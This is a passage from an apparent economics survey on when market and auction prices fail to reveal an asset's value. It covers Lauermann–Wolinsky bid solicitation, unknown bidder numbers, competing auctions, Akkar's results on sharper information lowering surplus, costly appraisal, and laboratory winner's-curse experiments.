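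The organiser knows the state and pays for each contact, so his decision to continue or stop amplifies the difference between states in how often voters veto. Suppose a voter vetoes with probability 2% in α and 0.5% in β, a contact costs the organiser 1, and a veto is worth 150 to him. In α, each contact brings an expected gain of 3, so he continues until he gets a veto. In β, it brings only 0.75, so he gives up. Voters veto four times as often in α as in β, but the organiser gets a veto almost always in α and almost never in β.

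These numbers can't be a full equilibrium. If the organiser contacted voters only in α, anyone he contacted would know the state was α and would veto, so he would then want to contact voters in β as well. He must therefore contact some voters in β, but few enough that a veto there stays rare.

Lauermann and Wolinsky's seller, like the organiser, knows the truth and pays for every visit, yet with bounded signals both qualities sell at the same price. His search would fail when the asset is Low only if buyers refused so often that further visits weren't worth the cost. But any single buyer with a top signal would then profit by accepting, so none of them holds back. Voters, in contrast, hold back because each of them benefits when the organiser gives up in β.

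Voters who agree on which policy suits which state can still be manipulated by an informed organiser. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2014), in *Manipulated Electorates and Information Aggregation*, study an election whose organiser knows the state but wants the same policy whatever it is. He recruits voters at a cost, and they don't learn how many others he has recruited. As recruiting becomes cheap, there are equilibria in which he gets his preferred policy in either state.

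## Auctions whose price stops revealing the value

A bidder with good evidence can outbid her rivals and so put her evidence into the price, which a buyer who receives a private offer cannot do. Besides this competition, the theorems on large auctions assume that each bidder knows how many rivals she has, that the number of rivals is unrelated to the asset's quality, that she has no better use for her money elsewhere, and that the asset's value doesn't depend on what its owner does with it. Economists have dropped these assumptions one at a time and found large auctions whose price falls short of the value or reveals nothing about it.

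### Sellers who choose how many bidders to invite

A seller who knows whether his asset's quality is High or Low may invite more bidders in one case than in the other. Lauermann and Wolinsky analyse a first-price auction with n_H bidders if the asset is High and n_L if it is Low, and the bidders do not observe how many there are. The seller accepts any price, so the asset always sells, and the only question is what the price reveals about its quality.

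An invitation is evidence of quality, just as a visit is when a seller searches. If the seller picks bidders at random, being invited multiplies a bidder's odds that the quality is high by n_H/n_L. For a bidder with the best possible signal, the invitation and signal together multiply those odds by ℓ × n_H/n_L. Lauermann and Wolinsky prove that, in a large auction, the price is partly informative in every equilibrium if this product exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the winning bid is almost surely the same for both qualities in every equilibrium. The table applies their formulas to the running case, with even prior odds and ℓ = 4.

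| Bidders for a High asset per bidder for a Low one | ℓ × n_H/n_L | Average price if High | Average price if Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/5 | 0.8 | One price between 0.44 and 0.50 | The same price |

The dividing line is 1 because the winner of a large auction has a signal close to the top of the range, and the product is the ratio of the number of such bidders for a High asset to the number for a Low one. Suppose the product is below 1 but bids still rise with signals. The highest possible bid always wins, so a bidder who won with it would learn nothing about the asset. A bidder who won with a slightly lower bid would learn that few strong rivals had turned up, which is good news because a Low asset attracts more of them. The lower bid would therefore win a better asset on average. Competition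 pushes each bid up to the average value of the asset it wins, so bids would have to fall as signals rose, which contradicts the assumption.

A common bid can survive because ties are broken at random. In one of Lauermann and Wolinsky's examples, six bidders compete for a Low asset and two for a High one, and the signals have likelihood ratios between 2/3 and 3/2. Being invited to bid is therefore evidence that the asset is Low. Suppose everyone bids 0.35. Each bidder then wins half the time if the asset is High and one time in six if it is Low, so winning is evidence that the asset is High, and it exactly offsets the evidence from the invitation. The winner's estimate of the asset's value depends only on her signal and is at least 0.4, which is more than she bid. If she bid 0.36 instead, she would always win, so winning would no longer offset the evidence from the invitation. Even with the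 best signal, she would then value the asset at only 1/3, which is less than she bid. The result is the same if both numbers of bidders are multiplied by ten or by a million.

The bidders here submit identical bids without any agreement, although investigators usually treat identical bids as a sign of collusion. Lauermann and Wolinsky suggest that banks could likewise all quote the same terms without colluding when a borrower who knows his own risk decides how many of them to approach.

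This example fixes the number of bidders in advance, at six or two. If the seller could choose the number and knew that everyone would bid 0.35, he would pay for only one invitation, and the pattern would not hold. Lauermann and Wolinsky therefore look for an equilibrium in which the seller knows the quality, pays for each invitation and chooses how many to send. They construct such an equilibrium for signals with two outcomes, and the running case meets their conditions.

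Suppose an invitation costs one millionth, and bidders offer 0.45 after a good verdict and 0.15 after a bad one. The seller needs only one good verdict to get the higher price, but good verdicts are rarer for a Low asset, so he invites 50 bidders if the asset is Low and 8 if it is High. For an invited bidder with a good verdict, the odds that the asset is High are 4 × 8/50 = 0.64, a probability of 0.39, so she won't outbid the others at 0.45. If she ties with them, the assets she wins are worth 0.5 on average. No bidder gains by changing her bid, and the asset sells for 0.45 more than 99.99% of the time, whether it is High or Low.

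As invitations become cheaper, both numbers grow without limit, but their ratio approaches ln 0.8 / ln 0.2, or about 0.14. The product is then 0.55, still well below 1. The seller ends up with a very large number of bidders but a price below the asset's average value.

The same market also has an equilibrium in which the price partly reveals the value. *A Common Value Auction with Bid Solicitation* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2012) proves that such an equilibrium always exists when bids lie on a fine grid. In the running case, I calculate that a seller with a High asset then invites about two-thirds as many bidders as one with a Low asset. The average price is a little under 0.6 for a High asset and a little over 0.4 for a Low one, so the price is less informative than in an ordinary auction but still informative.

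The complete failure therefore occurs only in some equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which one bidders will play. Lauermann and Wolinsky prove that the uninformative equilibrium exists for certain kinds of signals but leave open whether it exists for all kinds. Their construction also works when signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence of a high value, a case in which an ordinary large auction would reveal the value.

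### Bidders who can't count their rivals

The number of bidders can be uncertain without depending on quality. Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin (2005), in *Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders*, study auctions of many identical objects in which each winner pays the highest losing bid. The numbers of winners and losers both grow large, so the conditions of Pesendorfer and Swinkels hold, except that bidders don't know how many people are bidding.

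In one example, the value can lie anywhere in a range, and each bidder's reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the value. There are k objects and either 4k or 8k bidders, with equal probability. If a bidder with reading x knew there were 4k bidders, she would bid x − 1/4, because the marginal winner ranks a quarter of the way down from the highest reading and has a reading about 1/4 too high. If she knew there were 8k, she would bid x − 3/8.

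A bidder who doesn't know the turnout subtracts 1/3. This is closer to the 3/8 that would be right at high turnout than to the 1/4 that would be right at low turnout, because she is twice as likely to be in the larger auction. The price therefore settles at 1/12 below the value when turnout is low and 1/24 above it when turnout is high, however large k becomes. Someone who sees the price but not the turnout can't tell whether the price is too low or too high.

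Harstad and his co-authors prove that, when the fraction of bidders who win stays away from 0 and 1, the price converges to the value if and only if uncertainty about that fraction vanishes. Bidders don't need to know their exact number, so being unsure by a thousand when there are about a million bidders would do no harm.

The seller can remove the problem by promising to sell to a fixed fraction of bidders, for example k objects if 4k bids arrive and 2k if 8k arrive. Every bidder then subtracts 1/4, and the price equals the value at either turnout. The promise also benefits the seller, because without it the price in the example averages 1/48 below the value.

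The theorem covers every symmetric equilibrium in which bids rise with signals, but such an equilibrium may not exist. Harstad and his co-authors consider an auction of one object where the number of bidders is equally likely to be two or some larger number. They find such an equilibrium when the larger number is at most five and none when it is six or more.

The theorem also assumes a continuous range of values. If the asset can only be High or Low, the price can reveal its quality even with more uncertainty about turnout. Suppose again that there are 4k or 8k bidders for k objects, with the finer signals used earlier, where a signal is at most x with probability x if quality is Low and x⁴ if it is High. The marginal signal is then about 0.75 or 0.88 for Low quality and 0.93 or 0.97 for High, depending on turnout. Bids can jump from almost 0 to almost 1 between 0.88 and 0.93, so the price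 reveals the quality. If there are instead 4k or 16k bidders, the marginal signal is 0.938 for Low quality with 16k bidders, slightly above the 0.931 for High quality with 4k. Bids would have to be lower at 0.938 than at 0.931, so no equilibrium with rising bids exists.

Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, examine a similar difficulty with a single object for sale. Bidders submit sealed bids in a first-price auction, and the number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution with the same mean for both qualities of the object.

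A bidder may now win with a low bid because her rivals had bad signals or because she had no rivals. A bidder with the worst possible signal wins only if she is alone, and one with the best signal always wins, so neither learns anything about quality from winning. The winner's curse is worst for bidders with middling signals. In one of Lauermann and Speit's examples, likelihood ratios run from 2/3 to 2. With nine rivals expected, these ratios imply that winning with a middling signal divides the odds of a high value by about 3.

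With many bidders, competition drives bids close to the asset's expected value given a win. That value falls and then rises as a bidder's signal improves, but equilibrium bids can't fall. In the example, an equilibrium in which bids always rise with the signal exists when a bidder expects five rivals, but not when the bidder expects nine. If bids must be multiples of some small unit, bidders with low signals choose one of two neighbouring bids, while those with high signals still bid more when their signals are better. If bids can be any number, a large auction has no equilibrium.

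This may affect the price less than it affects the bidding, because the bidders who crowd together have low signals and rarely win a large auction. But when the seller invites fewer bidders for a High asset, the crowding can occur at the winning bid. Lauermann and Wolinsky conjecture that their results carry over to Poisson turnout, with the ratio of the average numbers of bidders in place of n_H/n_L. If they are right, turnout that is uncertain but unrelated to quality would leave the winning bid about as informative as in an ordinary large auction.

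### Bidders who can choose another market

In standard models, a bidder who stays out of the auction gets a payoff of zero. Atakan and Ekmekci instead let bidders choose between two simultaneous auctions of identical objects, whose common value is equally likely to be High or Low. Each bidder wants one object and picks an auction after seeing her signal. Winners pay the highest losing bid. One auction has a reserve price c and the other has none. The reserve price in one auction can stop the price in the other from revealing the value.

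In their illustration, 200 of 1,000 bidders know the quality and the rest know nothing. There are two auctions of 300 objects each, one free and one with a reserve price of 0.6. If only the free auction existed, its price would approach the true value as the market grew in these proportions. If both auctions existed and every bidder knew the quality, the free auction's price would also reveal the value.

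With both auctions and 200 informed bidders, the free auction's price cannot be close to 1 for High objects and 0 for Low ones. If it were, the uninformed would avoid the other auction, since they value an object at 0.5 and would have to pay at least 0.6. When the objects were High, the informed would all go to that auction, because 200 people bidding for 300 objects pay only the reserve price. The free auction would then have only uninformed bidders, who would bid 0.5, so its price could not be close to 1.

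In equilibrium, a few informed bidders stay in the free auction, just enough to raise its average price for High objects to 0.6 and make the two auctions equally attractive. Atakan and Ekmekci's formulas imply about 15 such bidders in a market of 1,000 and about 145 in a market of 100,000. Their number grows only with the square root of the market, as do the random fluctuations that obscure their bids. The free auction's price is therefore no more informative than a single reading with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. An onlooker who guesses the quality from it is wrong about 31% of the time, however many bidders there are. The price in the other auction is 0.6 for either quality, so it reveals nothing.

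Atakan and Ekmekci prove that when signals are bounded, whether prices reveal the value depends on the number of objects per bidder in the free auction. Below a cutoff, the free auction's price reveals the value in every symmetric equilibrium. Above it, neither auction's price reveals the value in any symmetric equilibrium.

The running example shows where the cutoff comes from. Suppose there are 100 bidders, each with a 0.8 chance of a correct verdict, and 50 objects in the auction with a reserve price of 0.6. For simplicity, assume the number of correct verdicts always equals its average. If the free auction's price matched the value, nobody could profit there, so bidders with good verdicts would go to the reserve auction for as long as they could win an object. If quality is High, 50 of the 80 bidders with good verdicts leave. The same fraction, five-eighths, of the 20 bidders with good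 verdicts leaves if quality is Low.

| Quality | Good verdicts left in the free auction | Bad verdicts in the free auction |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 7.5 | 80 |

Suppose the free auction has 40 objects, and an irrelevant detail of the signal ranks bidders with the same verdict. The 40th bidder is then halfway down the bidders with bad verdicts if quality is High, but only 41% of the way down if it is Low. Because the marginal bidder ranks lower when quality is High, bids that rise with signals can't produce a higher price for High objects. With 30 objects, the marginal bidder still has a good verdict if quality is High, and the price reveals the value. The cutoff is 37.5 objects, and it falls as the other auction offers more objects.

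When signals are bounded, the auction with the reserve price never reveals the value, no matter how few objects the free auction has. If its price were 1 for High objects and at least 0.6 for Low ones, bidders would expect to lose money, so nobody would bid.

The price can fail to reveal the value even without a second auction. In a 2016 version of the paper, Atakan and Ekmekci let bidders choose an outside investment that gains a fixed amount if quality is High and loses the same amount if it is Low. The investment is worth zero on average, but with enough objects per bidder it prevents the auction price from revealing the value. Optimistic bidders take the investment, and pessimistic bidders prefer the auction, where they can avoid a loss by bidding zero. If instead both markets are auctions without reserve prices, and there are fewer objects than bidders, both prices reveal the value.

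### Winners who must decide how to use the asset

An owner often has to make a decision before the asset yields anything. *Auctions, Actions, and the Failure of Information Aggregation* (Atakan and Ekmekci 2013, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) gives the example of farmers who buy parcels of land at auction and then choose between wheat and rice without knowing which will do better.

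In these auctions, good news about one state need not always raise the asset's value. Suppose a parcel of land is worth 1 if planted with the right crop, rice or wheat, and 0 if planted with the wrong one. The land is worth most to a farmer who is certain which crop is right, and least to one who thinks the two equally likely. Evidence for rice makes it less valuable to a farmer who was planning to grow wheat.

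This calculated example uses their construction for a very large market. Rice is the right crop with probability 0.75, and there are enough parcels for half the farmers. Each farmer's signal s lies between 0 and 1, with density 0.5 + s if rice is right and 1.5 − s if wheat is. Higher signals favour rice, but even the lowest signal leaves the two crops equally likely, so no farmer would strictly prefer to plant wheat based on her own signal alone.

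In equilibrium, every farmer with a signal below about 0.628 bids 0.795, and the others bid more. If rice is right, 48.9% of farmers bid more than 0.795, and if wheat is right, 25.5% do. There are enough parcels for 50% of farmers, so in both cases some are left over and are assigned by lottery among the farmers who bid 0.795. The highest losing bid is therefore 0.795 in both cases, so the price doesn't reveal which crop is right.

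Winning or losing the lottery gives a farmer information about which crop is right. A farmer who bids 0.795 gets a parcel about 2% of the time if rice is the right crop and 33% of the time if wheat is. Winning therefore multiplies the odds in favour of wheat by 15, so she plants wheat.

A bidder who expects a profit at a tied price would ordinarily bid a little more to be sure of winning. Here, if she did that, she would lose the evidence she gets from winning a lottery. The farmer with the lowest signal is 94% sure of wheat if she wins by lot, so her parcel is worth 0.94. If she outbid the others, she would be certain to get a parcel, but it would be worth only 0.5 to her, and she would pay 0.795.

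Farmers who bid above 0.795 learn nothing from winning and plant rice. About 2% of the parcels get the wrong crop if rice is right, but 51% do if wheat is right. Overall, one parcel in seven grows the wrong crop, compared with one in four if nobody had a signal and almost none if all the signals were pooled.

An onlooker could tell the two cases apart from the auction's other records if they included how many parcels were allocated by lot. The share is about one in fifty if rice is the right crop and about half if wheat is.

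Whether the price fails to reveal the state depends partly on which equilibrium the farmers play. Atakan and Ekmekci show that under certain conditions on the prior, the signals and the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the price reveals nothing. They also prove that the price can't fully reveal the state in any symmetric equilibrium where bids never fall as signals rise. If bids rose strictly from the lowest signal up, a price set by a very low signal would make wheat almost certain. A farmer with an even lower signal would then value the land more highly and outbid the farmer above her, so farmers with low signals have to bid the same amount. Atakan and Ekmekci don't characterise equilibria in which bids sometimes fall as signals rise, and one of those might reveal the state.

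The result also requires that each crop be the better choice in one state and that choosing the wrong crop be costly. If rice were the better crop in both states, evidence for the more profitable state would always raise the land's value, and the price in a large auction would again reveal the state.

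## When better-informed buyers make the market worse

A market with private offers can gain evidence because more buyers join or because each buyer learns more. The second has happened in lending, bond trading and property investment, where buyers now have much better data and software than they once had. Akkar holds the number of buyers fixed, improves everyone's signal, and finds that surplus can fall.

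By the statistician David Blackwell's definition, one experiment is more informative than another if randomly scrambling its results can imitate the other experiment. Anyone who decides alone does at least as well with the more informative experiment, whatever the decision. If both experiments have only two outcomes, a good verdict and a bad one, the more informative experiment has a likelihood ratio at least as high for the good verdict and at least as low for the bad verdict.

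In the running example, these ratios are 4 and 1/4. A lone buyer is never worse off if the good verdict's ratio rises or the bad verdict's ratio falls. With several buyers, the two improvements have different effects.

### Stronger good news and stronger bad news

Akkar's Theorem 2 covers signals with two outcomes. Surplus rises or stays the same as good news gets stronger. As bad news gets stronger, surplus may rise at first but eventually falls. Both results hold in the most and least selective equilibria.

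With three buyers and a reservation price of 0.6, surplus is 0.052. If the good verdict's likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 9, surplus more than doubles, to 0.127. If instead the bad verdict's ratio falls from 1/4 to 1/9, surplus drops to 0.038. A lone buyer's surplus would rise in both cases, from 0.100 to 0.129 with the first change and to 0.114 with the second.

The next table keeps the good verdict's ratio at 4 and varies only the bad verdict's. The figures are calculations for c = 0.6.

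| Likelihood ratio of a bad verdict | 1 buyer | 2 buyers | 3 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| 1/2 | 0.071 | 0.084 | 0.073 |
| 3/8 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| 1/4 | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.052 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.027 |

In the bottom row, a bad verdict proves that the asset is Low, so no buyer refuses a High one. But each buyer still gets a good verdict on a quarter of Low assets, so three buyers together take 58% of them. These three buyers create about a third as much surplus as three buyers whose bad verdicts are only weak evidence that the asset is Low.

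### A second test for some of the buyers

Akkar explains the difference by describing the better experiment as the old one followed by a second test, which only some buyers take.

A second test for buyers with good verdicts can strengthen good news. Raising their likelihood ratio from 4 to 9 requires a test that passes 96% of High assets and 43% of Low ones. If the asset fails, the two results together have a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the same as a bad verdict, and the buyer refuses. The test changes the outcome only if somebody would have bought the asset and now all three buyers refuse it. All three then hold evidence as poor as a bad verdict, so the odds of High are 1/64. Each buyer refuses when she only suspects that the others also had bad evidence, and she would have even more reason to refuse if she knew. Blocking these sales can therefore only help.

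Giving the second test to buyers with bad verdicts strengthens bad news. To lower its likelihood ratio from 1/4 to 1/9, the test must pass 57% of these buyers' High assets and under 4% of their Low ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the buyer's combined ratio to 4, and she accepts. But the test changes the outcome only for assets that all three buyers would otherwise have refused, and nearly all of those are Low. By calculation, 12% of the assets it adds to the market's sales are High, and all the added assets sell for 0.6. The buyer can't tell that everybody else has rejected the asset, because a bad verdict followed by a pass gives her the same likelihood ratio as a good verdict.

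Akkar borrows names for the two cases from credit scoring, where a loan officer may overrule an algorithm. A negative override turns an acceptance into a rejection, and a positive override does the reverse.

### When other buyers' refusals don't matter

Suppose bad news gets only very slightly stronger. An asset that sells only because of the change then almost always has one buyer with good evidence and n − 1 buyers with bad verdicts. Selling it is worthwhile if

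prior odds × (ratio of a bad verdict)^(n−1) × (ratio of a good verdict) ≥ c/(1 − c).

If this holds, Akkar calls adverse selection irrelevant, meaning that a buyer with a good verdict would accept even if she knew that every other buyer had refused. The same inequality determines whether the last buyer to join a market adds surplus, so the answers for the running case match the earlier ones. At c = 0.2 adverse selection is irrelevant with up to three buyers, and at c = 0.6 it matters with two or more. In the table, surplus with two buyers peaks at a ratio of 3/8, where 4 × 3/8 equals the threshold of 1.5.

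According to Akkar's Proposition 4, once the inequality fails, stronger bad news lowers surplus or leaves it unchanged, provided that a buyer starting from the prior would refuse after a bad verdict. This condition matters at low prices. With five buyers at c = 0.2 in the least selective equilibrium, they accept everything while the bad verdict's ratio is above 1/4, and surplus is 0.300. When the ratio falls below 1/4, they start to refuse after bad verdicts, and surplus jumps to 0.333. Surplus then declines as bad news gets stronger, to 0.324 when bad verdicts are conclusive.

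### Signals with more than two grades

Real evidence comes in many grades, so "stronger good news" has no single meaning. Akkar instead uses small steps that each split one signal into two, one slightly better and one slightly worse. Every Blackwell improvement is a finite chain of such splits, so it is enough to know what each split does.

By Theorem 3, the split never lowers surplus if buyers were accepting after the original signal. If they were refusing, it never raises surplus unless adverse selection is irrelevant for a buyer with the better of the two new signals, meaning that she would buy even if she knew that all the others, following their existing rule, had refused.

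The exception does not guarantee a gain. With two buyers at c = 0.6 and a bad-verdict ratio of 1/2, adverse selection is irrelevant, since 4 × 1/2 exceeds 1.5, but making bad verdicts conclusive still lowers surplus from 0.084 to 0.069. The first few extra sales add surplus, but the later ones lose more than the first ones gained.

Using the theorem requires knowing which signals buyers accept. Proposition 6 gives an analyst who doesn't know this a simpler test for the most selective equilibrium. She first checks that the signal being split is too weak to justify buying even at the prior. She then supposes that every other buyer refused because of that same signal, the mildest reason for refusing that she needs to consider. If the better new signal still wouldn't justify buying, the split can't raise surplus.

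In 2024 guidance, the European Central Bank wrote that "institutions should be more restrictive with positive overrides than with negative ones". As Akkar notes, regulators usually defend such rules by questioning lenders' judgement. His argument would justify the same rule even for lenders with sound judgement, as long as borrowers can apply to one lender after another without disclosing refusals.

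### Telling buyers less

Blurring bad news can raise surplus, since sharper bad news can lower it. Akkar considers a regulator who wants to maximize surplus and can blur each buyer's signal in any way, for instance by banning the use of certain data. The regulator needs only two messages, "accept" and "refuse", because a buyer uses the information only to choose between those two actions. Under the best policy, the regulator sends "accept" for signals above some cutoff, possibly choosing at random for signals at the cutoff. Buyers must find it in their interest to follow the advice.

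By Corollary 9, when the reservation price is at least as high as the prior, the regulator's best advice is the most permissive advice under which adverse selection is irrelevant. That is, a buyer with the weakest signal that produces "accept" would still want the asset if she knew that everyone else had received "refuse".

At c = 0.6, the regulator should turn a share q of good verdicts into "accept" and send "refuse" in all other cases, with q solving

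4 × [(1 − 0.8q) / (1 − 0.2q)]^(n−1) = 1.5.

The table gives the solution and the resulting surplus.

| Buyers | Good verdicts that become "accept" | Surplus if buyers see their verdicts | Surplus with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 34% | 0 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 17% | 0 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0 | 0.063 |
| Limit | Tends to 0 | 0 | 0.062 |

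In a very large market, this advice produces an average of 0.327 "accept" messages for a Low asset and 1.308 for a High one. An auction with the same reserve price attracts the same average number of willing bidders, because its marginal bidder also reasons as if nobody else wanted the asset. Surplus is therefore again about 0.062.

Buyers would follow this advice. In the limit, a buyer told "accept" has odds of 2.6, well above 1.5, and a buyer told "refuse" has odds of 0.65. But most buyers with good verdicts are told "refuse". If such a buyer could see her own verdict, her odds would also be 2.6, and she would buy. The scheme therefore depends on hiding evidence that each buyer would pay to see.

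This is consistent with the theorem that surplus falls to the no-information benchmark in a large market with bounded good news. The theorem holds the experiment fixed as the number of buyers grows, while this regulator redesigns the advice for each market size. An "accept" always has a likelihood ratio of 4, but a "refuse" becomes less informative as n grows, so a visit is less bad news than it would be under fixed advice. If the regulator kept the advice designed for ten buyers, surplus would fall to 0.006 with thirty buyers and to zero with forty.

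The same recipe fails at c = 0.2. It calls for an average of 0.92 "accept" messages for a Low asset and 3.70 for a High one, but a buyer who receives "refuse" still has odds of about 0.40 that the asset is High. She needs odds of only 0.25 to buy, so she buys anyway.

Proposition 8 covers such cases. Of the advice that buyers would follow, the regulator should choose either the most permissive advice under which adverse selection is irrelevant or the strictest under which it is not. With ten buyers at c = 0.2, the calculated optimum is to relay about half of the good verdicts, which raises surplus from 0.311 to 0.332. With a hundred buyers, it is to relay one in eight, which raises surplus from 0.300 to 0.308. The gain vanishes as the market grows. These gains assume that buyers play the most selective equilibrium. In another equilibrium, they all ignore the advice and buy, and surplus is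 0.300.

### When buyers have to pay for evidence

Buyers in these examples get their signals for free. In *Chunky Information and Adverse Selection* (Cavounidis, 2022), buyers choose how much to learn. Appraisers, such as venture capitalists looking at a start-up, see a prospect in random order without knowing how many others have turned it down, and each decides what research to buy when it reaches her. The paper examines how many of them can make a profit.

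If research comes in arbitrarily small amounts, all the appraisers can do some research, however many there are. An appraiser who is losing faith in a prospect stops when her belief falls to the point where more research is just short of being worth its cost. Suppose another appraiser plans to do no research and refuse everything. If she is the first to see a prospect, her belief should equal the prior. If others have already refused it, her belief should equal their stopping point. She can't tell which is the case, so her belief is an average of the two. That average is above the stopping point, so some research must be worth buying.

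The conclusion reverses if every test costs at least some minimum amount and appraisers can repeat or combine tests. Only a limited number of appraisers can then profit. They can no longer stop researching exactly at the margin, so their refusals are worse news about the asset's value than they would be if appraisers could adjust their research in small steps.

Cavounidis proves the limit on active appraisers by showing that too many would lead to one of two contradictions. If some prospects regularly fail with every appraiser, total spending on tests grows without bound while the gains stay bounded. If some appraiser accepts nearly every prospect, the accepted ones are on average no better than an untested one, and an appraiser would do better to test again before accepting. In one plotted example, five appraisers are enough to keep a sixth from doing any research.

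An appraiser who is never visited pays nothing, so crowding plays no part in this result. The two results are consistent. Sufficiently fine tests let any given number of appraisers all profit, but once a minimum cost is fixed, they cannot all profit if there are too many of them.

Whether appraisers can repeat a test matters too. In the running case, suppose a verdict costs 0.02, each buyer can get only one, and she buys the asset only if the verdict is good. At a price of 0.6, three buyers can all cover the cost, but four can't. At a price of 0.4, any number can, because a buyer's odds that the asset is good never fall below 1 to 4 after a visit, and at those odds a verdict is worth 0.032, more than it costs.

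At a price of 0.4, buyers would order a second test if they could. In a large market, a good verdict leaves a buyer with even odds that the asset is good, so buying immediately is worth 0.10 to her, while testing again is worth 0.18 after the fee. But if every buyer waited for two good verdicts, a visit in a large market would divide a buyer's odds by 16 instead of 4, and no test would be worth its fee.

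An appraiser can also exploit this effect. In another of Cavounidis's examples, a prospect brings a gain or a loss of 1, and a test costs 0.125. Suppose the prior probability of a gain is 53.5% and the test is right 62% of the time, which meets the example's conditions. Normally nobody would test, and the first appraiser to see the prospect would take it, for a total expected gain of 0.07.

If one appraiser publicly commits to testing and to following the result, the others put the chance of a gain at 49.5% when the prospect reaches them, so they refuse. She then earns 0.03 alone, which is more than an equal share of the original total gain of 0.07 if there are at least three appraisers. The total gain falls by more than half, from 0.07 to 0.03.

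### Which markets reward expertise

A market's structure also affects how much its traders choose to learn. *Can Decentralized Markets Be More Efficient?* (Glode and Opp, 2016) compares two ways of selling an asset to two buyers. On an exchange, the seller posts one price to both, and if both accept, the asset goes to one of them at random. In a decentralised market, he makes an exclusive offer to one buyer and, if she refuses, tries the other, though the opportunity to trade may disappear before he does. Everyone knows which buyer comes first. Before trading starts, buyers can pay to raise their chance of learning what the asset is worth to them.

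Suppose first that each buyer is uncertain about her private gain from owning the asset. The gain is 4 or −2 with equal probability, learning it with probability π costs 7.5π², and the second buyer is still available 80% of the time. Glode and Opp's formulas imply that each buyer on the exchange learns her gain with probability 5.1%. In the decentralised market, the first buyer learns hers with probability 10% and the second with probability 0.4%.

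The first buyer invests more because no rival can take the asset if she wants it. Surplus after the cost of learning is higher in the decentralised market (1.065) than on the exchange (1.039), even though delay prevents some trades.

Their conclusion changes if buyers learn about a component of value that matters equally to the seller. Trade then creates the same gain whatever that component turns out to be, so learning about it can't prevent a wasteful sale. It only helps a buyer avoid overpaying, and it prevents some sales that should have happened. The exchange does better here because it gives buyers less reason to acquire the information. Their 2020 article on the same question, *Over-the-Counter versus Limit-Order Markets*, adds that decentralised trading concentrates expertise in a few well-connected dealers, so fewer traders pay to learn the same thing.

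The asset with a reservation price of 0.6 is closer to their first case, although its value is common to all buyers. The seller's price doesn't depend on quality, so a buyer who learns the quality knows whether a sale is worthwhile. But expertise in their model means a chance of learning the quality for certain. At c = 0.6, if each buyer learns the quality with probability π and otherwise learns nothing, she buys only when she knows it is High, and surplus is 0.2 × [1 − (1 − π)^n]. This rises with both expertise and the number of buyers, because a buyer who knows the quality can ignore other buyers' refusals. Akkar's warning is about better information that still leaves buyers uncertain, especially when it gives them stronger evidence for refusing.

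In other models, information harms people who didn't acquire it. In Fishman and Parker's *Valuation, Adverse Selection, and Market Collapses* (2012), some investors pay to value real projects, which creates adverse selection, and prices are lower when there is more valuation. In Thereze's *Adverse Selection and Endogenous Information* (2023), consumers see a product's price and can then learn how much they value it. Learning improves their own choices but worsens the mix of people who buy, and making information easier to get can make the market less efficient.

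Traders don't necessarily avoid experts, either. Chaderina and Glode (2024), in *Trading Against Expert Dealers*, model investors who prefer dealers who handle a large volume of trades and know little. Large volume also makes expertise more profitable, so the most sought-after dealers are often the best informed.

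## What laboratory, credit and housing data show

The theorems assume that bidders allow for the winner's curse and that buyers in a private market allow for refusals they can't see. Laboratory auctions test the first assumption directly. The evidence on unseen refusals comes mostly from mortgages and houses.

### Auctions with more and fewer bidders

In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to business students, in groups of 4 to 26. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin (2001) call this the first demonstration of winners overpaying, but point out that the bidders had no practice or feedback.

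Their own experiments supplied both. In each auction the value is random, and each bidder gets a reading that is equally likely to lie anywhere within a fixed distance of it, such as $30. The highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Everyone then sees the value, the bids and the readings, and bidders who run out of cash have to leave.

With four bidders, the highest reading averages $18 above the value, and with seven it averages $22.50 above. Just to avoid losses, a bidder must therefore bid further below her reading when she has more rivals. In equilibrium, everyone bids about $30 below their reading, which leaves the winner an average profit of $12 with four bidders and $7.50 with seven. The profit shrinks further as more bidders join, so the price approaches the value, as in Wilson's theorem.

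| Bidders | Actual profit per auction | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

Among the beginners, four in ten went bankrupt, and 82% of winning bids were higher than the object's average value to the person with the highest reading. The other two rows come from *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986), whose bidders had all taken part in at least one earlier experiment.

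With six or seven bidders, the average price was only 54 cents above the average value, closer than it would have been in equilibrium. This was an accident, because bidders became more aggressive as rivals joined, and nothing in this behaviour would have stopped the price from rising further above the value in a larger auction. When the winner pays the runner-up's bid, equilibrium bids should fall as the number of bidders rises, but bids in the laboratory didn't change.

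Equilibrium theory predicted that the seller would earn $1.78 more when the experimenters announced the lowest reading. With six or seven bidders he earned $1.79 less, apparently because the announcement made the most optimistic bidder more cautious. With three or four bidders his revenue rose, but by only 38% of the predicted amount.

People who can't lose more than their starting cash have a reason to gamble, but simulations showed that a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable, and 48 of the 50 bidders always had at least that much. Barry Lind and Charles Plott largely reproduced the losses in another laboratory, where they let people work off their debts by photocopying and doing other chores.

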